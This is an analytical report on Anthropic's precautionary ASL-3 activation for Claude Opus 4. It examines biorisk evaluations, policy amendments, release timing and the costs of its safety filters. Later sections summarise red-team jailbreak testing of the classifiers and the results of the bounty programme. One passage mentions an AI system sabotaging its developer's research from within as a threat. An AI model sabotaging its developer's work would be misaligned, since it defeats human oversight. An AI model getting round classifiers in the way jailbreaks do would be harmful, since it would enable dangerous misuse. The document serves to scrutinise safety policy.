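Both of Anthropic's May reports also cited as evidence the judgment of several of the outside specialists who tested Opus 4. They said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Experienced testers may well notice a change that does not show up in scores on saturated question sets. But Anthropic gave no example or measurement to support the remark, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give it.

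### The case for acting before the answer was in

Anthropic's reports and the public remarks of Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, amount to an argument in four steps.

1. The company cannot show that Opus 4 is far enough below the threshold.
2. It takes longer to settle the question as models get closer to the threshold.
3. The protections are almost ready.
4. The company should therefore apply them now and keep evaluating the model.

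The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was not asserting that Opus 4 was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He also said that Anthropic's modelling suggested a novice might be able to use the model to make a pandemic pathogen. The critical failures in every plan and the flat score on the knowledge questions are evidence against that risk. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, mixed evidence like this is enough to require the protections.

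The policy has no method for combining an uplift of 2.53, a virology score of 83% and the worries of a group of specialists into a decision. Another company could have cleared the model on the same results, because the main trial's result was under its limit. Anthropic took the more cautious view, though its published thresholds did not require it to.

The claim that testing slows down near a threshold has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that individual scores have a spread (standard deviation) of σ and that the true average is a distance *d* from the line. The number of participants needed to place the average on one side of the line with a given confidence is roughly

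$$n \approx \left(\frac{z\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

where *z* is larger for greater confidence. Taking the control group's 25% as exact, Sonnet 4's average of 42% was 28 points below the 70% line, and Opus 4's was seven points below. Opus 4 was four times closer, so it would take about 16 times as many participants to clear it with the same confidence. A group of eight to ten would become a group of about 130 to 160.

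More participants would reduce only the sampling error, not the uncertainty about how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. That success depends partly on practical skill that people learn by doing the work. Anthropic said that the experts it consulted disagreed about how much of a barrier the need for this skill is, and that it had funded longer studies to find out. Such studies are hard to fit into the month or so that the policy ideally allows for an assessment. A developer can partly control the delay, however, by starting larger trials on earlier models and deciding how much to spend on them.

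Because Anthropic had prepared the protections early, it could act on its doubts in May without holding back Opus 4 for the months of work that the filters had taken. Having the protections ready made compliance easier, but it had no bearing on whether the model was dangerous or whether the policy required ASL-3.

The readiness of the safeguards may also have influenced Anthropic's judgement about risk. In February, when the safeguards were unfinished, Anthropic considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far away" from the threshold despite a reported uplift of 2.1 and a virology score that could not rule out ASL-3. In May, when the safeguards were nearly finished, it considered Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 too close to the threshold. But the regraded figures show a real difference between the models, and Deloitte's specialists saw one too. The simplest explanation is that Opus 4 was more capable.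 The public record does not rule out that readiness had some influence, because Anthropic has never had to make this judgement about a borderline model with no safeguards available.

### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to rule out CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. It had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards, so it would have had no finished standard to apply if it had not been able to rule out CBRN-4.

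It relied on three evaluations:

- **Creative biology questions.** SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test has no pass mark, and Anthropic treated the similar scores as weak evidence only.
- **Computational biology tasks.** The models had to carry out six analysis and design tasks with specialist software. On four of them, all the models were clearly below the mark that would raise concern. On each of the other two, a substantial share of the outputs were above it, but the models could get high scores on some tasks by recalling or looking up published results.
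- **Expert conversations.** One specialist spent two days with versions of the model that had no safety training. The specialist found that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable overall as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic concluded from this that Opus 4 was "still far from the ASL-4 threshold". The conclusion is plausible, since a model that still makes critical errors when advising novices is unlikely to add much to a team of experts. But the evidence is weaker than that wording implies. Two of the three evaluations mainly compare Opus 4 with its predecessor, which helps only if the predecessor was itself far below the threshold. Anthropic also called its account of the ASL-4 threats preliminary.

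The scoring was less cautious here too. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each creative biology question, Opus 4's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81. The company preferred the average because an attacker could not check which answers were correct. That is a good argument about novices, but ASL-4 concerns state programmes, whose expert teams are better placed to check. On the ASL-3 virology tasks, where the expected attacker is a novice, the company had counted the best of five.

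The follow-up also had to cover the automation of AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was below both thresholds for that.

### The right to return to ASL-2

In its announcement, Anthropic said that returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 would depend on concluding that the model had not *surpassed* the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is stricter, allowing ASL-2 only if a model is *sufficiently far below* the threshold. A model just under the threshold would therefore meet the announcement's condition but not the policy's. To remove the ASL-3 protections under the policy, Anthropic would have to show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it could not do in May.

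Precaution is easier to choose when it can be reversed. If the decision were permanent, a developer would have more reason to wait for certainty, and customers whose legitimate questions the filters block would have no prospect of relief. The drawback is that Anthropic has little reason to finish the evaluation. With ASL-3 already in place, the result would make a practical difference only if it showed that Opus 4 was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold, and Anthropic set no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

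### Doubt and proof as triggers

The lack of a finding also made it harder to tell whether Anthropic had kept its other promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had promised in 2023 to define thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models, and that the evaluations were missing. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define the thresholds. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article then asked whether the company had technically broken the promise, since it had not determined that Opus 4 was past the ASL-3 threshold. A duty that applies once a model reaches a level is easy to dispute if the developer adopts that level's safeguards without determining whether the model has reached it.

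The more important limit for anyone designing a triggered obligation is that Anthropic met its obligation before it had a finding, when the protections were nearly complete. The episode therefore provides no evidence of what the company would do if it proved that a model was dangerous and had no adequate protections for it.

A company under commercial pressure can read mixed evidence favourably. Once it has established that a model is past the threshold, it can no longer argue that the old safeguards are sufficient, and it must either use the policy's fallback measures or change the policy. Withdrawing the model would be especially damaging if customers already relied on it.

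The same duties apply if the company is only in doubt and the protections are late, but whether those duties take effect then depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic did not face that situation in May 2025 either. Its caution over a result of 2.53 is a good sign, but acting on that caution was a much smaller burden than a long delay would have been.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes reducing this discretion by having developers set several warning levels in advance, each triggered by partial evidence. This would leave less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in, and could also make it easier for outsiders to follow decisions about models between two thresholds. The levels would work only if the underlying measurements stayed stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, would have reached a warning level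 set at an uplift of 2 under Deloitte's original grading, but not under the updated rubric.

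## Whether the release was delayed or the standard changed

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and its ASL-3 protections on the same day. The protections may have been ready in time, or Anthropic may have held back a finished model until they were. The company may also have relaxed the requirement to match what was ready, and it did narrow the ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before the launch.

### What the record says about a wait

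A search of Anthropic's publications and the launch coverage found no planned release date for Opus 4 and no report that its release was held back until its protections were ready. The closest thing to a scheduled date is 22 May, when Anthropic presented the model at its first developer conference, which it had announced weeks earlier. That date does not show when Opus 4 was finished, though a conference does put pressure on a company to have something to present.

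Anthropic's own account is mostly about its intentions. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that deciding early had let it develop and test the protections "before we needed them". In its longer report on the protections, it promised to discuss the timing of meeting the standards and explained why it had acted early, but it gave no date on which the safeguards or the model were finished. Fortune (2025) noted on launch day that the company did not say what had triggered the move to ASL-3.

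The most useful contemporary evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. "We really don't want to impact customers," he told Perrigo earlier in May, while Anthropic was finalising the measures. So three weeks or less before the launch, the protections were not quite finished, and Kaplan was thinking about how they might affect customers. Perrigo understood him to mean that customers might leave if the policy prevented Anthropic from releasing new models. Kaplan may also have had wrongly blocked requests in mind. He did not say, on either reading, that a model was already waiting.

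Kaplan also said Anthropic could influence the industry for the better if it showed that it could constrain itself without hurting its business. That gave the company some reason not to publicize a short delay, so its silence is weak evidence that there was no delay.

TestingCatalog (2025), a site that reports on unreleased AI products, described leaked text from Anthropic's internal web pages, posted the day before the launch, which labelled Claude 4 as not intended for production use. That label would be surprising if the model had been finished for weeks, but it may have applied only to the staff preview.

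Delaying the release that spring would have hurt Anthropic commercially. According to 9to5Mac, Claude had been developers' favourite for coding through most of 2024 but had fallen behind in the weeks before the launch, after several updates from OpenAI and Google. Those companies were also releasing models without waiting for safety documentation. Fortune reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a model card and that Google had published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Such commercial pressure makes a long voluntary delay less likely and changing the requirement more tempting.

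### The gaps between releases

If the protections had delayed Opus 4 for a long time, there might be an unusually long gap in Anthropic's release schedule. The table leaves out the small Haiku models that Anthropic released separately.

| Release | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 family, including Opus | 4 March 2024 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 124 |
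| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| **Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4** | **22 May 2025** | **87** |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |

Anthropic released Opus 4 87 days after its previous model release, compared with an average of 119 days for the three earlier gaps. This is evidence against a delay of several months, but a delay of a few weeks is still possible because Anthropic was speeding up its releases. Its next models came out at intervals of 55 to 75 days, so it could, for example, have finished Opus 4 after 65 days and held it for another 22.

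Unfinished safeguards are a poor explanation for most of the long gap between Opus models. heise online's *AI long-distance runner* described Claude 4 as arriving "after a long wait", since Anthropic had kept the third generation of Opus for over a year. The two Opus releases were 444 days apart, but 357 of those days had passed by the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic decided only after that launch to put stronger protections on its next top model.

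Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, which is modest evidence against a long delay. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 for ASL-2, so it did not need the new protections. If only Opus 4 had been delayed, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 earlier and won back some of the programmers it was losing. But companies like to launch a family of models together, and might well accept a delay of two or three weeks to do so.

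Taken together, the evidence makes a delay of months unlikely and leaves a delay of days or weeks open.

### How to calculate a delay

The length of a release delay depends on how the lead time for the protections, *L*, compares with the warning time before the model is otherwise ready, *W*:

$$\text{release delay} = \max(0,\; L - W)$$

The formula takes the larger of zero and the difference because protections that are finished early do not make the model arrive any sooner.

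In these two examples, the count starts on 15 October 2024, when Anthropic published its ASL-3 plans, 219 days before the launch. The other dates are invented.

- **Preparation finishes early.** The protections take 200 days and are ready on 3 May 2025. The model is ready on 22 May, after 219 days. The difference is 200 − 219 = −19, so the delay is zero. The protections sit finished for 19 days, and the company launches on 22 May.
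- **Preparation finishes late.** The model is ready on 3 May, after 200 days, but the protections take 219. The delay is 219 − 200 = 19 days. The finished model waits, and the company again launches on 22 May.

Anyone outside the company would see exactly the same thing in both cases. If nothing else holds up the launch, the time to release, *R*, is simply the longer of the two durations:

$$R = \max(L,\; W)$$

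The public record gives *R* and neither of the quantities on the right, so none of the three candidate lead times settles the question.

If Anthropic published the day on which Opus 4 was ready apart from its safeguards, the delay would be *R* − *W*. If it instead showed that the safeguards were complete before launch day, they could not have been holding up the launch at the end. A regulator who wanted to know how long a triggered obligation delays a release could require developers to record, at the time, when the model was otherwise ready and when its safeguards were complete.

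Even those records would need careful interpretation. A company can finish both the model and the protections and still wait for a conference, in which case *R* is longer than either duration and part of the wait has nothing to do with safety. A delay can also go unrecorded. If managers know the filters need two more weeks, they have no reason to stop improving the model, so they may spend the two weeks on further training or testing and then declare both finished on the same day. The model would have been released sooner without the obligation.

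Readiness is also partly a judgement. In its report, Anthropic wrote that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls as unfinished work. Outside auditors had already examined an early design of those controls and suggested important improvements. A team in this position can nearly always find a reason to take another month or decide that what it has is good enough, and the stated requirement is supposed to limit that choice.

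The lead time therefore depends on what the standard requires as well as on the engineering work. Suppose the standard in the first example above also required protection against employees with access to the weights, and that this would take 79 days longer. The lead time would rise from 200 to 279 days, and the delay from zero to 60. If the company then removed that requirement, the delay would return to zero even though no one had worked faster.

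### The amendment of 14 May

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote about which insiders Anthropic must stop from stealing model weights under the ASL-3 Security Standard. The previous text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

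| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access, or can request it for a limited time | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded as "sophisticated" |
| Employee whom a state has recruited or coerced | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A junior researcher who is allowed to request an hour's access is a "sophisticated" risk, even if an accomplished security engineer who cannot reach the relevant systems is only a "basic" one. The standard still counts employees in general among the attackers it covers, but the footnote excludes those who would find it easiest to steal the weights.

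The new definition also affects two-party authorisation, Anthropic's main control on access to the weights. Anyone eligible to use that procedure now falls into the excluded category, because they can request time-limited access. The control makes theft by these employees harder, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it was enough to stop them. There is no evidence that the company removed any protection when it changed the footnote. It said in the policy and again at launch that it would keep working on the threat from sophisticated insiders.

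### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained the change separately for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, it argued that the main concern is an AI system sabotaging the company's work from within, which does not require theft.

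The most detailed public criticism came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt the day after the launch. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had "quietly" lowered the bar at the last minute. He doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights or how many employees could access one. If the phrase covers everyone who works with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could include a large share of the technical staff.

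Greenblatt's next objection concerns outside attackers. The standard still requires Anthropic to be highly protected against organised cybercrime, but criminal groups often break into companies by taking over an employee's account or device. If a company could not stop an employee with access from taking the weights, he doubts that it could stop a criminal using that employee's account.

Anthropic could have met the standard for hackers and failed it for insiders. A hacker on a stolen laptop lacks the employee's physical security key and has to persuade a colleague to approve a strange request, while the real employee has the key and a plausible reason. Still, the two problems are similar enough that excluding one weakens the assurance about the other.

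On biological weapons, Greenblatt argued that thieves might want the model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely. This exposes a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, because a single theft followed by publication would give the whole world a copy without safeguards. The number of people who could then use the weights matters more than the number of employees who could steal them. Anthropic can reply that this is much less likely than a jailbreak, which seems right for a model whose danger was uncertain. Greenblatt said he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less for this threshold.

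He was much less persuaded about research automation. A model that can do the work of an entry-level researcher could speed up AI development considerably, and a careless or hostile group that stole one would gain the same advantage. The ASL-3 Security Standard also has to suffice until a model reaches the next research threshold, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. In effect, Anthropic had decided that insiders with access could remain out of scope until then. This is the stronger half of the criticism, because sabotage by the model and theft of the model are separate risks, and Anthropic's explanation addresses only sabotage. The concern did not affect the launch of Opus 4, which Anthropic had judged to be below both research thresholds.

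### Did the amendment save the launch date?

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy. If the company concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and its security met the new wording but not the old, then it was out of compliance until the wording changed. He did not claim that this had happened, and he listed innocent explanations:

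- Anthropic may have used temporary measures that met the older, higher bar but were too costly to keep.
- A late security check may have exposed a weakness, which the company then covered with a temporary fix until it had changed the policy.
- It may have made its decision about the model's capabilities after 14 May.

The last of these would have left at most eight days before the release, and Greenblatt hoped that it was wrong. The formal decision could come that late without disrupting anyone's plans, because Anthropic had already chosen to apply the protections regardless of the test results. But a company that can schedule the decision around a change in its rules has considerable control over when its obligation begins.

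The best evidence about the motive appeared nine months later, in Karnofsky's account of the disagreement among staff over ASL-3 security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the strict reading, which covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". To guard against such employees, a company might need a second person to inspect every command that touches the weights, or might have to disconnect the computers that store them from the internet, and either measure would badly slow its researchers.

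If the strict reading was correct, the lead time was longer than the warning time, and Anthropic faced a delay that the amendment removed. If not, the company had been on schedule all along, and the amendment only put in writing what some staff already understood. Karnofsky does not discuss the amendment, and his account of the disagreement is consistent with either reading.

The wording favours the strict reading. Because it lists employees among the attackers and then makes an exception for one rare type, most readers would assume that all other employees are covered. In its own summary, Anthropic was a little more careful and said that the old text had *explicitly* excluded only that type, which leaves open the possibility that it had excluded others by implication. But Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the risk did not warrant protection against either group of insiders, not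 by presenting it as the clarification of an ambiguity.

The amendment lowered the written requirement, and it probably spared Anthropic a choice between delaying Opus 4 and claiming compliance on a doubtful reading of the earlier wording. That wording stood until eight days before the release, which supports this inference but does not prove it. Anthropic has not said when it began to consider the amendment, and a team that checks its work against a standard line by line will naturally find unclear passages shortly before the deadline.

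The policy allows such changes if the board approves them and the company publishes the new text and a record of the differences before they take effect. Greenblatt gave Anthropic credit for the public record, and "quietly" is fair only in that the company did not draw attention to the change. However, the procedure has no minimum notice period, so Anthropic may amend a requirement days before it has to meet it. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to hold a model to the version that was in force when the model's testing began.

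### The promise to define ASL-4

The other dispute over a changed requirement concerned a promise from 2023. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In a more detailed passage, it said it would define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models, meaning before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. The purpose was to ensure that the company would never have to write a standard while a model that might need it was awaiting release.

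On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without having kept this promise. How accurate that is depends on what counts as defining a level.

| Part of the definition | What Anthropic promised in 2023 | What Version 2.2 contained |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To define them before training ASL-3 models | CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| Warning sign evaluations | To define them before training ASL-3 models | None |
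| Protections | To define them by the time it reached ASL-3, if "define ASL-4" includes them | An outline only: the weights must be safe from state-level attackers |

The thresholds were reasonably specific. Anthropic said, for instance, that a model would reach CBRN-4 if it could bring a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The policy did not include the evaluations, but the company had some, and on launch day it published the results of three that it had used to rule out CBRN-4. It did not have a set of tests and pass marks fixed in advance, which was the point of the original promise.

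An Anthropic spokesperson first told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had redefined an ASL as a set of protections rather than a class of models. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy did define the ASL-4 capability thresholds. In an online discussion of the article, an Anthropic employee said it was false that ASL-4 was undefined and pointed to the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds.

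The employee was right about CBRN-4 but wrong about AI R&D-4, which requires only ASL-3 security, as a participant in the discussion pointed out. The research threshold tied to ASL-4 is AI R&D-5. The article's author replied that the 2023 promise had covered evaluations as well as thresholds, which the employee's answer did not address.

One participant in the discussion apologised after the employee's reply. Obsolete added Anthropic's later response to its article and clarified that the company had recorded the change in a redline, a copy of the policy with the edits marked. Obsolete did not withdraw its main claim, and it had no reason to withdraw what it said about the evaluations.

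The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 does not quite match Anthropic's changelog, which lists the decision to drop the promise under Version 2.1. That version took effect on 31 March 2025, five weeks after the company warned that its next models might need ASL-3 and 52 days before it released Opus 4. Anthropic wrote there that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of protections.

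That reasoning has some merit, because a model can be near the limit for biology and far from it for research automation, which makes a single next level for all capabilities awkward. But the replacement requires less of Anthropic, which could have dropped the numbered levels and still promised to publish the tests for each higher threshold before any model reached the one below.

The public notice was also uneven. The dropped promise appears plainly in the policy's changelog, but the web page that summarises each version mentions only the new commitment. Obsolete asked what a commitment is worth if the company can retract it without public scrutiny, and the spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not update the policy "at any time" because it had a defined process for doing so. Both descriptions are accurate. The process requires approval from the board but not from any outsider, and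 Anthropic used it again in February 2026 for a rewrite that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, turned some of the company's unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

Whether Anthropic broke the promise before dropping it depends on when Opus 4's training triggered the ASL-3 evaluations. If that happened before 31 March, the company should have defined the ASL-4 evaluations first or stopped training; if later, the promise had already lapsed. Anthropic has not published that date either. It could also argue, as one reader of Obsolete's article suggested, that a model under precautionary protections had never reached ASL-3.

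The two changes probably had very different effects on the release. Anthropic had enough material on CBRN-4 by May to run three evaluations, so writing them into the policy with pass marks would have taken modest extra work, though it would have made the follow-up assessment harder to pass by judgement alone. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic could not have secured the weights against employees with authorised access in the time available. If the older security wording had stayed in force and meant what it appears to mean, Anthropic would have had to find an interim measure that gave the same protection or hold back Opus 4.

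## The protections in use, May 2025 to early 2026

In the nine months after launching Opus 4, Anthropic neither established that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold nor returned it to ASL-2. It released five more models under the same protections and made the filters much cheaper to run.

### Later models and their release dates

After the launch, Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It judged this by comparing scores on automated tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses all of the company's models together, sets out the rule.

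| Model | Release | Protections | Days since the previous ASL-3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | ASL-3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | ASL-3 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | ASL-3 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | ASL-3 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | At least 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | Fewer than 28 |

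The three gaps in 2025 average 62 days, about half the 119-day average before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There is no sign that the protections slowed launches once Anthropic had built them. They may still have delayed each launch by a few days, but other things were speeding up the company's releases and would have hidden a delay that small.

The new rule also removed a slow test, the planning trial, from the schedule for the most capable models, which now get ASL-3 without it. Anthropic reserves the trial for models below the frontier, where a good result could exempt a model from the stricter protections. As a result, the company has no newer figure from its most direct test, and it reused the uplift of 2.53 measured for Opus 4 in its assessment of Opus 4.6.

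The difficult decisions now concern the smaller models. Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on one of the long virology tasks, close to the 80% mark, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

### What the filters cost to run

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no total cost but has published figures for the filters. The early 2025 research version added 23.7% to the cost of computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The filters at launch were smaller, so they probably cost less.

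In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement, its *next generation constitutional classifiers*, which add roughly 1% to compute. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), describes the three steps used to reach that figure.

1. They replaced the separate input and output filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool, because some attacks disguise an answer so that it looks harmless on its own, but it cost about 50% more.
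2. They put a cheaper filter in front of it. The cheap filter checks everything and passes on only the suspicious tenth or so of the traffic. It can afford to be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
3. They replaced the cheap filter with a "probe", a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while it writes. The final system costs less than a fortieth as much as the single filter in step 1.

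The numbers roughly agree with each other. Adding half to 23.7% gives about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%.

The researchers ran the final system for a month on real Sonnet 4.5 conversations in shadow mode, where it scored conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them, which would mean 50 refusals per 100,000 conversations. The research version would have added about 380, though the two figures come from different traffic.

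Wrongly flagged questions affect biologists most, so an average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on them. In May 2025 Anthropic tested retraining a filter to stop newly discovered attacks. The success rate of similar attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions wrongly flagged in one graduate-level biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology could correct this. It has not published a comparable figure for the newer system.

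### How well the filters held

Outside testers attacked each design, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table shows compute relative to the single filter in step 1, which is set at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts |
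|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 67 | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Single filter for both | 100 | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 19 | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then a probe and filter combined | Under 3 | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The fall from 19 to 5 rests on a single high-risk jailbreak, found in 198,000 attempts on the newest design. If that design were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would have found about 3.7 on average, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 in about a million attempts, which is better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in robustness.

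Testers found no universal jailbreak for the newest design in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the previous design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic also raised its top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000. At that rate, a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find pays $900 an hour instead of $520. Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025.

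At launch, Anthropic had expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. By February 2026 it knew of none. This was better than it had predicted, although the result depends on the company's own searches. Fixing the jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer than Anthropic had hoped. It did not say how long the fixes took, which matters because repairing jailbreaks promptly is one of the Deployment Standard's seven criteria.

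### Exemptions and gaps

Anthropic exempts some customers who need answers that the filters block. One large life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them. Anthropic also offers Claude without the filters on US government networks that require a security clearance. In November 2025 it began granting exemptions to individual employees instead of whole organisations, and added a check on whether a customer's work could itself increase the risk.

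By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" one of the four layers in its October 2024 plan, the slower monitoring of past conversations, because the results were not useful enough to act on.

The coverage also had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in a later risk report that the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. These people were not the general public, and the disclosure does not show that anyone misused the access. But the Deployment Standard covers more than public products, and the filters were one of its main protections.

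### A threshold that stayed unresolved

By February 2026 Anthropic's models had scored too high on nearly all the quick tests that might otherwise have shown they were safe. Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% on the first long virology task and Opus 4.6 scored 91% on the second, both above the 80% threshold for ruling in ASL-3. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four sets of laboratory skills questions.

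Anthropic still did not determine whether its ASL-3 models met the threshold. It wrote that they "potentially do meet" it, but with high uncertainty, because the skills of likely attackers were unknown, experts disagreed over hands-on practice, and the tests used harmless substitutes for the real tasks. All of this was known when the company chose its 80% mark, so passing that mark evidently might not settle whether a model met the threshold.

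Other developers have this problem too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight developers in 2025 and found that published biology benchmarks were common but saturated quickly, and that their implications for the actual danger were uncertain.

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, more than nine months after the activation and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

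### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published trial of whether chatbots help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

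The participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

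Neither difference was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the advantage in cell culture was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was significant.

So few people finished that the main comparison provides very little evidence. Two more successes in the group with language models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

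The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models might thus reduce novices' chances of success by about a quarter or more than double them. Participants with language models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

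The upper end of that interval is just below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. This does not mean that the model passed, because Anthropic's ratio compares scores for written plans, while this one compares success rates in laboratory work.

Other details suggest the obstacle was partly practical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. The participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas the attackers in Anthropic's definition of the threshold have up to a year. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

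The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in two months. It cannot show that Opus 4 was far below the threshold, which a return to ASL-2 would have required. Participants could also switch between companies' models, so the trial does not measure Opus 4 separately.

### Whether this was Anthropic's trial

When Anthropic announced its new policy on 24 February 2026, it mentioned "supporting an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, who thank four Anthropic employees for help designing and running it. Part of the funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

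Some doubt remains because neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky names the study. None of the listed grants came directly from Anthropic, and staff from five other AI companies also helped. Karnofsky described the results of his trial as "forthcoming" six days after Hong and colleagues had posted theirs. He may have drafted that passage earlier or meant a different trial.

### Why slow studies help only one side

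Anthropic blamed the ambiguity especially on timing, because more powerful models are available by the time such a study is complete. The dates support this, since Anthropic released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the 237 days between the first session and publication. Participants got Opus 4.1 only four days before their sessions ended.

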